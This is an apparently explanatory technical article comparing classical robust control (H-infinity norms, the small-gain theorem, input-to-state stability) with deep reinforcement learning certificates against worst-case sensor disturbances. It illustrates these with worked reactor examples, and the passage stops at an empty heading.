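# Guarantees against worst-case sensor disturbance in classical robust control and deep reinforcement learning

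## The control loop, the sensor disturbance and what counts as a guarantee

Feedback control uses measurements to steer a physical process. A sensor measures the process, a controller computes an action from the measurement, and an actuator such as a valve, motor or heater carries out the action. The process responds, the sensor measures it again, and the loop repeats. Engineers call the process, such as a tank, generator or vehicle, the plant. In robust control, which took its modern form in the early 1980s, engineers use a mathematical model of the plant to look for a controller whose errors they can bound in advance, even when the measurements are wrong. Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network by trial and error to act as the controller. These networks often perform very well but usually have no such bound.

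*Feedback Control Theory* (Doyle, Francis and Tannenbaum, 1990) introduces its subject with the control loop that aligns the mirror of the Keck telescope in Hawaii. The ten-metre mirror consists of 36 hexagonal segments. Sensors in the gaps measure how far neighbouring segments have slipped out of line, and three pistons behind each segment push it back. Gravity, wind and the changing night temperature all disturb the mirror, and feedback can counter them because the sensors register the slippage. But a faulty gap sensor can cause the pistons to push a perfectly aligned mirror out of shape, because the controller has no information about the alignment except the sensor readings.

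*Feedback Systems* (Åström and Murray, 2006) calls anything that drives the plant off course a load disturbance, and calls error in the sensor reading measurement noise. Sensor disturbance, written v, is slightly broader than measurement noise. It is the reported value minus the true value, whether noise, a fault or an attacker caused the difference. *Feedback Fundamentals* (Åström, 2019), a lecture given at Lund, lists "Feedback feeds measurement noise into the system" as one of feedback's two bad properties, along with instability. In the lecture's formulas, P is the plant's map from input to output and C is the controller's map from reading to action. A load disturbance at the plant's input reaches the true output through P/(1 + PC), and a sensor error reaches it through −PC/(1 + PC). The second expression is the first multiplied by −C, the controller with its sign reversed.

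### A false reading, step by step

A plant small enough to work out by hand makes this concrete. Think of a chemical reactor whose reaction speeds up as it warms, and let x be its temperature in degrees above target. Left alone, any deviation grows by 20% per step: 1 degree becomes 1.2, then 1.44, then 1.73. The same happens below target, where a cooling reaction slows and cools further. With a controller attached, the example plant is

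x(t+1) = a·x(t) + u(t), with a = 1.2,

where the reading is y = x + v and the controller applies u = −k·y. The number k sets how hard the controller reacts. With k = 0.7 and an accurate thermometer, each step multiplies the deviation by 1.2 − 0.7 = 0.5, so a 1-degree error halves every step and soon vanishes.

Now let the thermometer read one degree too high, permanently, in a reactor that starts exactly on target.

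| Step | True deviation x | Reading y | Action u | Next deviation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | −0.7 | −0.7 |
| 1 | −0.7 | 0.3 | −0.21 | −1.05 |
| 2 | −1.05 | −0.05 | 0.035 | −1.225 |

After three steps the reactor is more than a degree too cold, although at step 2 the thermometer showed it almost on target. The deviation settles at −1.4, where the reading (−0.4) produces just enough heating (0.28) to hold the temperature steady. It does not settle at −1, where the reading would be zero, because the unstable plant would drift further from the target without heating. A one-degree error in the instrument therefore becomes a 1.4-degree error in the plant.

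If the thermometer is accurate but an outside source adds one degree at every step, the deviation goes 1, 1.5, 1.75 and settles at 2. Without the controller it would go 1, 2.2, 3.64 and keep growing, so the controller helps in this case. With a false reading, the plant equation becomes x(t+1) = (a − k)·x(t) − k·v(t), so a reading error v has the same effect as a push of −k·v, supplied by the controller. With the controller off, the error has no effect. But the controller still has to use the sensor, because this plant needs a k above 0.2 to stop the runaway growth.

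### How reinforcement learning produces a policy

The controller above has a single number, which a person can choose by hand. Reinforcement learning instead finds the control rule by trial and error. A designer writes a reward, a score for each step that is high when the plant behaves as intended. A computer then runs the plant through many trials, called episodes, usually in simulation, and adjusts the rule so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. Researchers call the rule a policy. When the policy is a neural network, which is a function with many adjustable weights, the method is deep reinforcement learning.

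*On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks* (Barbara, Wang and Manchester, 2024) defines the goal of training as finding the weights that maximise the expected value of r(0) + ρ·r(1) + ρ²·r(2) + …, where r(t) is the reward at step t and ρ, a number between 0 and 1, makes early rewards count for more. The expectation is an average over starting states and random disturbances, both drawn from known distributions.

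*The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy that controlled a heating network at a research factory in Darmstadt. Every three minutes the policy received storage temperatures, heat demand and energy prices, and picked one of three settings for each of four machines. The reward was a weighted sum of running costs, temperature deviations, switch-ons and a few other penalties. The policy was trained on seven-day episodes in a calibrated simulator. Over 90 simulated days it scored a higher total reward than the factory's rule-based controller, −1345 against −1839. Over three days in the real plant it scored lower, −297 against −95, and the heat supply fell further below its target temperature (3.5 K against 1.1 K). The real runs began from different initial conditions and nobody tampered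 with the sensors, so the result doesn't measure the effect of sensor disturbance. It does show that a policy trained to maximise average reward in a simulator may not perform as well in the real plant.

Even an average from a perfect simulator would be no guide to the worst case, and the example plant is enough to prove it. Let the reward be −x² at each step and let the thermometer be accurate during training. A controller with k = 0.9 multiplies the deviation by 0.3 at every step, and one with k = 1.5 multiplies it by −0.3. The squares are the same, so both earn exactly the same reward from every starting state, and no amount of training will favour either. Now let the readings be wrong by up to one degree. The most damaging sequence of errors eventually takes the reactor 1.29 degrees off target with k = 0.9 and 2.14 degrees with k = 1.5. (Random sensor noise during training would separate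 the two, since k = 1.5 passes more of it on. It would still be scoring them on typical errors, and long runs of the most damaging ones are rare in random noise.)

Barbara and colleagues found the same thing with neural networks that swing a pendulum up and balance it. An ordinary network earned a test reward of −153, and a network built to limit how steeply its output can change with its input earned −157, so choosing by test reward would have slightly favored the ordinary one. The researchers then added small errors to the readings, at most 0.11 in a norm explained below, and chose them to do harm. The ordinary network could not keep the pendulum upright, while the other held it with minor oscillations.

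### Worst case over which disturbances?

The worst case is the sequence of disturbances, from a set fixed in advance, that does the most damage to a given controller. Probability plays no part, so a very rare sequence counts as much as a common one. The worst sequence depends on the controller. With k = 0.9 it is a constant offset, because each error pushes in the same direction as the remaining effect of the previous one. With k = 1.5 it is an error that flips sign at every step, because the effect of each past error also flips sign at every step.

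The word "robust" can refer to different sets of disturbances. The survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) contrasts ordinary reinforcement learning, which maximises expected return, with robust reinforcement learning, which optimises the return under the worst perturbation. The perturbations in that definition change the plant's dynamics or reward, so a policy can be robust in this sense even if nobody has considered false sensor readings.

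For sensor disturbance, the set is nearly always "everything up to size ε", where ε is the disturbance bound. The size of a signal over time can be measured by its peak, which is its largest absolute value, or by its energy, which is the sum of its squares over all time (an integral if time is continuous). If a thermometer always reads 0.1 degrees high, its error has a peak of 0.1 and infinite energy. An error of five degrees in a single reading has an energy of 25 but exceeds any peak bound below 5.

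On the example plant with k = 0.7, a one-degree false reading moves the state by 0.7 at the next step, and this effect decays to 0.35, then 0.175, and so on. If every reading may be off by one degree, the worst case is the sum of this series, 1.4. If the total energy of the errors may not exceed 1, the worst case is the square root of the sum of the squares, about 0.81. Both are correct guarantees for the same loop, but they assume different limits on the errors. Doyle and colleagues tabulate which kind of input bound yields which kind of output bound for linear systems. Limiting the input's energy limits the output's energy, and limiting the input's peak limits the output's peak, each with its own multiplying factor, but limiting the input's peak does not limit the output's energy.

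Work on learned policies is divided in the same way, and often uses ε for both kinds of limit. Barbara and colleagues limit the disturbance separately at each step, as do Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, instead give the attacker one budget for the whole episode, which in its most familiar version limits the square root of the disturbance's total energy. Over a 1,000-step episode, a per-step limit of 1 allows an error of size 1 at every step, while such a total budget of 1 allows a constant error of only about 0.03. The same ε therefore allows a constant error about 32 times larger under the per-step limit, and the gap widens with the length of the episode.

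With several sensors, the size of the disturbance at each instant also depends on the choice of norm. The ℓ∞ norm, which Andam and colleagues use, is the largest error on any one sensor. The ℓ2 norm, which Barbara and colleagues use for the pendulum, is the square root of the summed squared errors across sensors. If sixteen sensors are each off by 0.1, the disturbance has an ℓ∞ norm of 0.1 and an ℓ2 norm of 0.4, so a value of ε is not much use without its norm.

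### Four statements that are easy to confuse

People describe a controller as robust on the strength of four quite different statements.

"No attack tried has succeeded" describes the results of experiments, and its value as evidence depends on the attackers used. In the example plant, if a tester tries only a thermometer stuck one degree high, the reactor settles 1.15 degrees off target with k = 1.5 and 1.29 degrees off with k = 0.9, so k = 1.5 looks more robust. Under the sign-flipping attack, the order reverses, with errors of 2.14 degrees for k = 1.5 and 0.69 for k = 0.9. Similarly, Andam and colleagues found that the training settings that produced the strongest neural-network attacker against one policy were often ineffective against another, so testing with a handful of attackers can make a policy look much safer than it is. They used 2,328 learned attackers per policy, where earlier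 work had typically used 30 to 200. This gives much better evidence, but the set of allowed disturbances is infinite, so the search could still have missed a worse one. Training on attacked readings has the same weakness, because an attack unlike those in training may still work, as Barbara and colleagues point out.

A per-step action certificate is a proof that, in a given state, no allowed disturbance can change the policy's action or, where actions are continuous, that none can change it by more than a stated amount. For the example controller, it follows directly that the action changes by at most k·ε. The certificate covers only a single decision, so errors can still accumulate over several steps. In the table above, every action was wrong by exactly 0.7, the most such a certificate permits with k = 0.7 and ε = 1, and the accumulated errors left the reactor 1.225 degrees off after three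 steps.

A reward certificate guarantees that the total reward over an episode stays above a stated number under any allowed disturbance. Li and colleagues compute bounds of this type for a smoothed policy, which adds random noise to its own input before acting. The bound holds for the worst disturbance within the budget, but it applies to an average over the remaining randomness, or to a risk-averse variant of that average that also penalizes variability. A bound on the total can also allow a large temperature error at a single step. With reward −x² per step over 100 steps, where x is the temperature error in degrees, a certified total of −100 is compatible with a reactor that is one degree off throughout, or with one that is on target for 99 steps and ten degrees off at the other. A reactor that bursts at five degrees off target would survive the first case but not the second. Rewards like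 the one in Darmstadt, which add fuel costs to temperature deviations, make it even harder to draw conclusions about temperature from the total.

"The state stays inside this set for every allowed disturbance" is a closed-loop guarantee, and the proof is short for the example plant with k = 0.7. Suppose the deviation x is between −1.4 and 1.4 and the reading error v is at most 1 in size. The next deviation is 0.5·x − 0.7·v, whose size is at most 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4. So a reactor that starts in this interval never leaves it, however long it runs and whoever picks the errors.

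Classical robust control aims at this last kind of statement. Doyle and colleagues describe the design problem as finding a controller that keeps the signals that matter within a given size limit, for a given set of possible plants and a given set of possible outside signals, including sensor noise. Size may mean peak, in which case the result is a set the state cannot leave, or energy, which constrains the whole trajectory less directly. Either way, the proof is about the model, and Doyle and colleagues acknowledge that trusting the design on real hardware always takes a "leap of faith", which good modelling can shrink but not remove.

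When Xu, Lee and colleagues (2021) compared the two traditions in *How Are Learned Perception-Based Controllers Impacted by the Limits of Robust Control?*, there was much less theory of this kind for learned controllers, particularly for deep networks that work from camera images. The pendulum experiment shows part of the difficulty. The one-line proof for the reactor worked because the controller reacts with the same k everywhere. The ordinary pendulum network applies torque in opposite directions on either side of sharp boundaries. This is best when readings are exact, but near a boundary a tiny false reading reverses the torque, and no moderate value of k describes that reaction.

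## Gain, the H-infinity norm and the small-gain theorem

Control engineers call the largest factor by which a system can multiply the size of its input the system's gain. The reactor's controller, u = −k·y, has gain k. A rule that switches at zero from full torque one way to full torque the other, an idealised version of the ordinary pendulum network, has no finite gain. (For a neural network, the Lipschitz constant, which is the most the output can change per unit change of the input, does a similar job.)

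A plant's state depends on its whole history, so its gain has to compare whole signals. In *Input–Output Stability*, Teel, Georgiou and colleagues (2011) define a system as having finite gain γ if, for every input and every time τ, the output up to τ is at most γ times as large as the input up to τ. A signal's size can be its peak or the square root of its energy, and the gain can differ between the two.

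### Amplification in the example plant

If size means peak, the gain from sensor disturbance to state is the amplification: the largest eventual size of the state divided by the disturbance bound ε. For the example plant it has a short formula. Write c for a − k, the factor that multiplies the deviation at every step. A reading error v moves the state by −k·v one step later, by −k·c·v the step after that, and so on. Once the effect of the starting state has faded,

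x(t) = −k·[v(t−1) + c·v(t−2) + c²·v(t−3) + …].

No error is larger than ε, so the bracket is at most ε·(1 + |c| + |c|² + …), which equals ε/(1 − |c|) as long as |c| is below 1. Errors of size ε with the right signs come as close to this value as one likes. Therefore

amplification = k/(1 − |a − k|).

With a = 1.2 the formula applies for k between 0.2 and 2.2, and outside that range the loop is unstable.

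| k | Factor per step, a − k | Amplification | Most damaging errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 0.95 | 5 | constant offset |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.67 | constant offset |
| 0.79 | 0.41 | 1.34 | constant offset |
| 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.25 | constant offset |
| 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 | any error of full size |
| 1.5 | −0.3 | 2.14 | sign flips every step |

The amplification in the top row is high because the plant is unstable and k = 0.25 is barely enough to stabilize it. If the plant were stable, a controller that hardly reacts to its sensor would be little affected by a false reading. Here, with the thermometer stuck one degree high, the reactor now settles five degrees below target instead of 1.4, because the reading has to fall to −4 before the controller supplies enough heat. With a larger k, a reading closer to zero produces the same heat. Beyond k = 1.2 the controller overcorrects and the amplification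 rises again. No constant k brings the amplification below 1.2, and the lower bounds on T discussed later show whether a more elaborate controller could.

### Sensitivity and complementary sensitivity

The amplification formula applies only when the plant has a single state and the controller is a single number. For larger linear systems, engineers usually analyze the response at each frequency. If the input to a stable linear system is a steady sine wave, the output settles into a sine wave of the same frequency, with a different amplitude and a shift in time. The transfer function gives the change in amplitude and the shift as one complex number per frequency.

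With P for the plant and C for the controller, as in Åström's formulas, the closed loop has two central transfer functions:

S = 1/(1 + PC), the sensitivity, and T = PC/(1 + PC), the complementary sensitivity.

A sensor disturbance v moves the true output by −T·v. Since the reading is the true output plus v, the reading moves by (1 − T)·v, which is S·v. S also maps a change in the target to the tracking error, so good tracking requires a small S.

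For the example plant, P is 1/(z − 1.2) and C is k, where z is a point on the unit circle in the complex plane. The point z = 1 represents a constant signal, z = −1 represents a signal that flips sign at every step, and the points between them represent intermediate frequencies. With k = 0.7, a constant signal gives T = 1.4 and S = −0.4, which match the final deviation and reading with the stuck thermometer. A sign-flipping signal gives T = −0.47 and S = 1.47.

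S and T add up to 1 at every frequency, so they cannot both be near zero at once. Designers commonly make S small at low frequencies, where targets and loads change, and T small at high frequencies, where most sensor noise lies. This design does not correct for a thermometer that always reads one degree high, because a constant error has zero frequency, where S is close to 0 and T is therefore close to 1.

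### The H-infinity norm

The H-infinity norm of a stable linear system is its largest gain over all frequencies. For T in the example plant, the gain at a point z on the unit circle is k divided by the distance from z to c. The smallest such distance is 1 − |c|, so the norm is k/(1 − |c|), the same as the amplification.

The H-infinity norm is also the largest factor by which the system can multiply the square root of a signal's energy, so its square is the largest factor for the energy itself. Xu and colleagues connect this to the peak gain over frequencies using Parseval's theorem, by which a signal's energy is the sum of its energies at each frequency. If the system amplifies no frequency by more than a factor of 1.4, it cannot amplify the whole signal by more than that either. The bound is tight because an input with nearly all its energy near the worst frequency grows by nearly the full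 factor.

For the example plant with k = 0.7, the ratio of the state signal's root energy to that of the sensor error quickly approaches its limit of 1.4 as the error persists. A single reading that is off by one degree gives a ratio of 0.81, ten such readings in a row give 1.30, and a hundred give 1.39. No finite run reaches the limit, and no sequence of errors exceeds it.

A search over sampled frequencies can miss the peak of a frequency response. The lightly damped system 1/(s² + 0.000001·s + 1), where s is the continuous-time counterpart of z, has a gain of one million at frequency 1 but only about 100 at frequencies 0.995 and 1.005. Sampling attacks can miss the worst case in the same way. Doyle, Glover, Khargonekar and Francis (1989), in *State-Space Solutions to Standard H2 and H∞ Control Problems*, use a test that covers every frequency. It combines the model's coefficients and a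 trial number γ into one matrix, and the norm is below γ exactly when that matrix has no purely imaginary eigenvalue. Repeating the test with higher or lower values of γ gives the norm to any desired accuracy.

The example plant's peak gain and energy gain are equal, but in general they can differ. The difference matters because most limits on sensor disturbance are limits on the peak. Pearson and Boyd (1987) explain in *Design of l1 Optimal Controllers* that the H-infinity norm determines a system's RMS gain (root mean square, the average-energy measure), while the peak gain is the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of the response to a single unit input. Consider a filter that outputs its latest input, plus the one before, minus the one before that. Its peak gain is 3, which the inputs −1, 1, 1 reach, while its H-infinity norm is the square root of 5, about 2.24.

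The mismatch can be much worse in larger systems. *Comparison of peak and RMS gains for discrete-time systems* (1987) proves that the peak gain of a system with n states is at most 2n + 1 times its H-infinity norm. For a loop with four plant states, four controller states and a norm of 2, this bound allows a peak gain of up to 34. An engineer whose reactor must never be more than five degrees off target therefore still has to compute the peak gain.

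### The small-gain theorem

The systems so far have all been linear, but learned policies and most real plants are not. Zames (1966), in *On the input-output stability of time-varying nonlinear feedback systems Part one*, looked for conditions on the parts of a loop that keep the whole loop bounded, without assuming that the parts are linear or constant over time. His first theorem is that the closed loop is bounded if the open-loop gain, the gain once around the loop, is less than one.

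For two blocks the proof takes a few lines. Let block 1, say the plant, have gain γ₁ and block 2, the controller, gain γ₂. Block 1 receives e₁ = d₁ + y₂, an outside push plus the controller's output, and produces y₁. Block 2 receives e₂ = d₂ + y₁, where d₂ is the sensor disturbance, and produces y₂. Write |·| for the size of a signal up to time τ. Then

|e₁| ≤ |d₁| + |y₂| ≤ |d₁| + γ₂·|e₂| ≤ |d₁| + γ₂·|d₂| + γ₁γ₂·|e₁|.

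Moving the last term to the left gives (1 − γ₁γ₂)·|e₁| ≤ |d₁| + γ₂·|d₂|. If γ₁γ₂ is below 1, both sides can be divided by 1 − γ₁γ₂, and since |y₁| is at most γ₁·|e₁|,

|y₁| ≤ γ₁·(|d₁| + γ₂·|d₂|)/(1 − γ₁γ₂).

The outside signals therefore reach the plant's output with a finite gain. The subtraction is valid because signals are measured only up to time τ, and |e₁| is finite up to any finite time, even in a loop that might blow up later. The final bound is the same for every τ, so it rules out such a blow-up. The only other assumption is that the loop's equations have a solution.

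Teel and colleagues explain why this works with a picture. On a plot of the plant's output against its input, a gain of γ₁ confines the plant to a flat wedge around the horizontal axis, with slope at most γ₁. The controller maps the plant's output back to its input, so a gain of γ₂ confines it to a steep wedge with slope at least 1/γ₂. When γ₁γ₂ is below 1, the wedges touch only at the origin. Without external input, any signal in the loop must lie in both wedges, so it must be zero.

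The small-gain theorem uses only the gains of the plant and the controller, so its conclusions can be weak. Take a stable plant, x(t+1) = 0.8·x(t) + u(t), with the usual controller u = −k·y. Without the controller, a constant input of 1 drives x to 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 5, which is the plant's gain. The controller's gain is |k|, so the theorem guarantees a bounded loop only when 5·|k| is below 1, which for positive k means k below 0.2. But without disturbance, the loop multiplies x by 0.8 − k at each step, so it is stable for every positive k below 1.8.

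The theorem loses this range because it ignores signs. A controller with k = −0.2 also has gain 0.2, but it pushes the plant away from the target and makes the factor per step exactly 1, the edge of instability. The theorem has to cover both k = 0.2 and k = −0.2. Its bound on the effect of sensor disturbance is conservative for the same reason. At gain 0.1 the theorem bounds the amplification by 0.5/(1 − 0.5) = 1, while the true value is 0.33 for k = 0.1 and exactly 1 for k = −0.1. The theorem is therefore exact for the worst controller with a given gain but very conservative for a known, well-designed one.

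The theorem is therefore most useful when one block is unknown. *The Necessity of the Small-Gain Theorem for Time-Varying and Nonlinear Systems* proves that a modified version of the condition is both necessary and sufficient for a loop to remain stable under every perturbation in a class, such as the class of nonlinear time-varying perturbations.

The unstable example plant has infinite gain on its own, so the theorem cannot cover it directly. But it can cover what remains uncertain once a controller has stabilised the plant. Suppose the reactor's true growth factor is 1.2 + δ(t), where δ may change at every step. With k = 0.7,

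x(t+1) = 0.5·x(t) + δ(t)·x(t) − 0.7·v(t).

The known part multiplies the peak of an outside push by at most 2, and the unknown part has a gain equal to the largest |δ|. The loop is therefore bounded if |δ| stays within a limit D below 0.5, and the amplification is at most 1.4/(1 − 2D). If the growth factor is known to within 0.1, this bound rises from 1.4 to 1.75. A reactor with a constant growth factor of 1.3 reaches an amplification of 1.75, so the bound is exact in this case.

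### H-infinity synthesis

The methods above analyse a given controller, while H-infinity synthesis starts from a desired bound and finds a controller that meets it. Zames formulated the problem in the early 1980s, but the first general procedure, from 1984, required solving several matrix equations of growing size and produced complicated controllers with many states. The 1989 paper replaced it with formulas about as simple as those of older optimal control.

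The designer supplies a linear model with two inputs and two outputs. The inputs are w, which collects all external signals, including plant and sensor disturbances, and the control action u. The outputs are z, which collects the signals that should stay small, and the sensor reading y. Weights in the model set how much each signal matters at each frequency. The designer then picks a number γ and looks for a controller that keeps the H-infinity norm from w to z below γ.

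The solution consists of two Riccati equations, which are quadratic equations for a matrix. One, with solution X, belongs to the problem of controlling the plant when its state is fully known, and the other, with solution Y, to the problem of estimating the state from readings. A suitable controller exists exactly when both equations have solutions of the right kind (positive semidefinite and stabilising) and the largest eigenvalue of the product XY is below γ². If so, an explicit formula gives the controller, which has as many states as the model. It runs a copy of the model, corrects the copy with each reading, and computes its action as if the worst disturbance were acting. (The equations also arise in game theory, where the disturbance and the controller are opponents.)

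A one-state case can be done by hand. Take a reactor in continuous time whose deviation x grows at a rate of 0.2·x per minute, which is close to the example plant with one-minute steps. Let w consist of an outside push and a sensor disturbance, and let z consist of x and u. The two Riccati equations are then identical:

(1 − 1/γ²)·X² − 0.4·X − 1 = 0.

For γ = 2 the positive solution is X = Y = 1.45. The product XY is 2.11, which is below γ² = 4, so a controller exists. For γ = 1.5 the solution is X = Y = 1.75 and the product is 3.06, which is above γ² = 2.25, so no linear controller can achieve that bound. Repeating the test with other values of γ narrows the best possible value to 1.63. With the controller that the formula gives for γ = 2, a constant sensor error of one degree changes the reactor temperature by 1.22 degrees.

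The guarantee is that the loop is stable and that the root energy of z stays below γ times that of w, for every w of finite energy. This formulation requires w to include noise on every measurement, so the designer cannot assume perfect sensors.

To cover a real plant as well as the model, the designer adds an uncertain block Δ, like δ above, assumes a limit on its gain, and designs a controller whose bound holds for every Δ within that limit. Xu and colleagues did this for a simulated cart balancing a pole. They recorded trajectories under random forces, fitted a linear model to them, and computed the controller with the smallest worst-case H-infinity norm over all Δ of gain below 1. The limit on Δ is an assumption, and solving for the controller does not test it. If the reactor's growth factor turns out to be 1.8, outside the range covered above, then k = 0.7 lets the deviation grow by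 10% per step and the bound of 1.4 no longer holds.

### Optimal control without margins

Classical controllers do not all come with guarantees. The best-known example is the linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) method, the main form of optimal control in the 1960s. It assumes a linear plant and random disturbances with a known Gaussian distribution, on both the plant and the sensors, and finds the controller that minimizes the average of a weighted sum of squared deviations and squared actions. Like H-infinity synthesis, it solves two Riccati equations, one for control and one for estimation. The H-infinity controller of the 1989 paper becomes the LQG controller as γ grows without limit, which amounts to dropping the worst-case requirement.

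The method can give sensible results. For the example plant with exact readings and equal weights on x² and u², the discrete-time formula in *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Control and Estimation* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives k = 0.79. This gain has an amplification of 1.34, which is not far from the best value in the table.

By the late 1970s engineers also knew that linear-quadratic controllers that measure the whole state exactly have guaranteed margins, meaning that the loop stays stable as long as the plant differs from the model by less than a fixed amount. Doyle (1978) showed in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* that no such margins are guaranteed when the controller has to estimate the state from noisy readings.

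The proof is an example with two states, one sensor and one actuator. Doyle multiplied the actuator's effect by a factor m, which is 1 in the model, and worked out when the loop stays stable. The answer depends on q, the weight on deviations in the cost, and σ, the strength of the random disturbances. With f = 2 + √(4 + q) and d = 2 + √(4 + σ), the loop is unstable if m exceeds 1 + 1/(d·f). For q = σ = 1 that limit is 1.056, so an actuator 6% stronger than the model assumes destabilizes the loop. Increasing q and σ brings the limit arbitrarily close to 1, and there is a matching lower limit for actuators that are too weak. Engineers had often made these same changes, by reducing the weight on control effort or assuming a larger disturbance, believing they made a design less sensitive. Doyle added that stable plants can also have vanishingly small margins.

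The result applies to sensors as well as actuators. In a loop with one sensor and one actuator, an extra factor has the same effect on stability wherever it enters, so a sensor that reports 106% of the true value also destabilises the loop. Doyle's algebra also gives T = −d·f for a constant signal. A constant sensor error of one unit therefore moves the measured quantity by 17.9 units when q = σ = 1, and by about 10,400 units when q = σ = 10,000. Each controller minimises the average cost for the noise it was designed for.

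If the designer had instead required the H-infinity norm of T to stay below 2, the small-gain theorem would have guaranteed stability for every sensor scale error up to 50%. Lee and colleagues describe a trade-off in which LQG controllers can be arbitrarily fragile, while H-infinity controllers are provably robust but tend to be overly cautious in ordinary conditions.

The same holds when a computer searches for the controller step by step, as in reinforcement learning. Xu and colleagues report that Venkataraman and Seiler (2019) applied gradient descent to Doyle's example and also got poor margins, as one would expect, since the method targets the same kind of optimum. Soleymani and Jaillet (2026), in *Algorithmic Optimality Guarantees for Nonsmooth H∞ Output-Feedback Policy Search*, study search that minimizes the H-infinity norm. This objective has kinks and is not convex, so a search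 could in principle stall far from the best controller. They prove that, under certain conditions on the controllers involved, a point where the search has nearly stalled is also nearly optimal, and they derive convergence rates from this. A policy found this way has the same kind of bound as one from the Riccati equations, because the search directly reduces the worst-case gain. But their controllers are linear and their plant model is known, and neither is usually true in deep reinforcement learning.

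## Input-to-state stability and where it fails for sensor errors

A single gain describes a linear plant well, because doubling the disturbance doubles its effect. It may not describe a nonlinear plant, such as ẋ = −x³ + d, where ẋ is the rate of change of the state x and d is the disturbance. A constant disturbance of 1 moves the state to 1, where the two terms cancel. A disturbance of 0.001 moves it to 0.1, which is a hundred times the size of the disturbance. This ratio grows without bound as the disturbance shrinks, so the plant has no finite gain, although its state always ends up within the cube root of the largest disturbance.

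Input-to-state stability (ISS), which Sontag introduced in 1989, replaces the constant factor with a curve. A plant is ISS with respect to a disturbance v if there are two functions β and γ such that

|x(t)| ≤ β(|x(0)|, t) + γ(largest |v|)

for every starting state, every bounded disturbance and every time t. The function γ is continuous, starts at zero, and rises without limit as the disturbance grows (control theorists call this class K∞). The function β does the same as the starting distance grows, but for any fixed start it falls to zero as time passes (class KL). The first term is what remains of the starting error, and the second is a permanent allowance for the disturbance.

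For the example plant with k = 0.7, the definition reads

|x(t)| ≤ 0.5^t·|x(0)| + 1.4·ε.

If a reactor starts 10 degrees off target and its readings are wrong by up to half a degree, it is at most 0.625 + 0.7 = 1.325 degrees off after four steps. For other values of k, β(r, t) is |a − k|^t·r and γ is the amplification times ε.

Every stable linear plant is ISS, so the definition adds little for linear systems. A nonlinear plant can be stable when undisturbed and still not be ISS. Sontag's survey *Stability and Stabilization* gives the example ẋ = x + (x² + 1)·u. The obvious controller, u = −2x/(x² + 1), cancels the nonlinearity and leaves ẋ = −x, which brings any state back to zero. If the actuator adds a constant 1 to the controller's output, the loop becomes ẋ = −x + x² + 1, and a state that starts at zero goes to infinity in 2.42 units of time.

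### The Lyapunov test and the small-gain theorem for ISS

Checking the definition directly would mean checking every trajectory, so Lyapunov's method uses a condition that can be checked at each point. The condition involves an energy-like function V that is zero at the target, positive elsewhere, and grows without limit as the state moves away. Sontag's survey states the theorem that a plant is ISS exactly when it has a smooth V whose rate of change is at most −α(|x|) + γ(|v|), for some α and γ of class K∞. V therefore falls whenever the state is large compared with the disturbance.

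For the example plant, V = x² works if we use its change over one step instead of its rate of change. The next state is 0.5·x − 0.7·v. The square of a sum is at most twice the sum of the squares, so the next V is at most 0.5·x² + 0.98·v². V therefore falls whenever 0.5·x² exceeds 0.98·v², that is, when |x| is above 1.4·|v|. This is exactly the amplification found earlier by summing a series. The test also works when there is no series to sum, provided we can find a suitable V, and much of the work on neural-network certificates trains a network to serve as V.

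ISS assumes a limit on the disturbance's peak. A weaker property, integral ISS, deals with disturbances whose total over time is limited. In *Asymptotic Controllability and Input-to-State Stabilization*, Malisoff and Sontag use the plant ẋ = −x + x·d as their example of one that is integral ISS but not ISS. A constant d of 2 makes the state grow forever, but a d whose absolute value has a finite integral can only delay the state's return to zero.

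Jiang, Teel and Praly (1994) proved an ISS version of the small-gain theorem in *Small-Gain Theorem for ISS Systems and Applications*. The theorem covers two blocks in a loop, each ISS with the other's state as an input. Let γ₁ be the gain curve from the second block's state to the first's, and γ₂ the gain curve in the other direction. After one trip around the loop, a signal of size s has size at most γ₁(γ₂(s)). If this is below s for every s > 0, with some margin, the whole loop is ISS with respect to any other inputs. When both curves are straight lines with slopes γ₁ and γ₂, this is Zames's condition γ₁γ₂ < 1.

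Gain curves let the theorem cover blocks that have no finite gain. Suppose γ₁(s) = 0.5·√s and γ₂(s) = s². Neither block has a finite gain, since the first amplifies very small signals by arbitrarily large factors and the second does the same to very large ones. But γ₁(γ₂(s)) = 0.5·s, so the loop is ISS. Jiang and colleagues also show that if the condition holds only for signals above some size, the loop still satisfies a bound with an added constant, which they call practical stability. *A Lyapunov based nonlinear small-gain theorem for discontinuous discrete-time large-scale systems* (Grüne and Sigurani, 2014) gives a discrete-time version that does not require continuous dynamics.

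### Actuator errors: a general repair

Sontag's 1989 paper also contains a positive result about actuator errors for control-affine plants, ẋ = h(x) + G(x)·u, in which the factor multiplying the action may depend on the state but not on the action. If some continuous controller stabilises such a plant without errors, then another continuous controller makes it ISS to actuator errors of any size.

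Malisoff and Sontag give the recipe. Start with the stabilising controller K₁ and a function V that falls under it at some rate W(x). Let b(x) be the amount by which one unit of action raises the rate of change of V. The new controller is K = K₁ − b. With an actuator error d, the rate of change of V is at most

−W − b² + b·d ≤ −W + d²/4,

because b·d − b² is largest at b = d/2. If V is scaled so that W grows without limit, this is the Lyapunov test for ISS.

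For the plant whose state escaped to infinity, V = x²/2 gives b = x·(x² + 1), and the bound becomes −x² + d²/4, so the state ends up within half the actuator error of the origin. The constant error of one unit that made the first loop diverge now moves the state to 0.49.

The recipe needs the action to enter in this simple way. Malisoff and Sontag's counterexample is ẋ = −x + x²·u², which is stable without control. If the state starts at x = 4 and the actuator error has size 1 and always the same sign as the controller's action, the square of their sum is at least 1. Then ẋ is at least x² − x whatever the controller does, and the state reaches infinity within 0.29 units of time.

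### Freeman's plant

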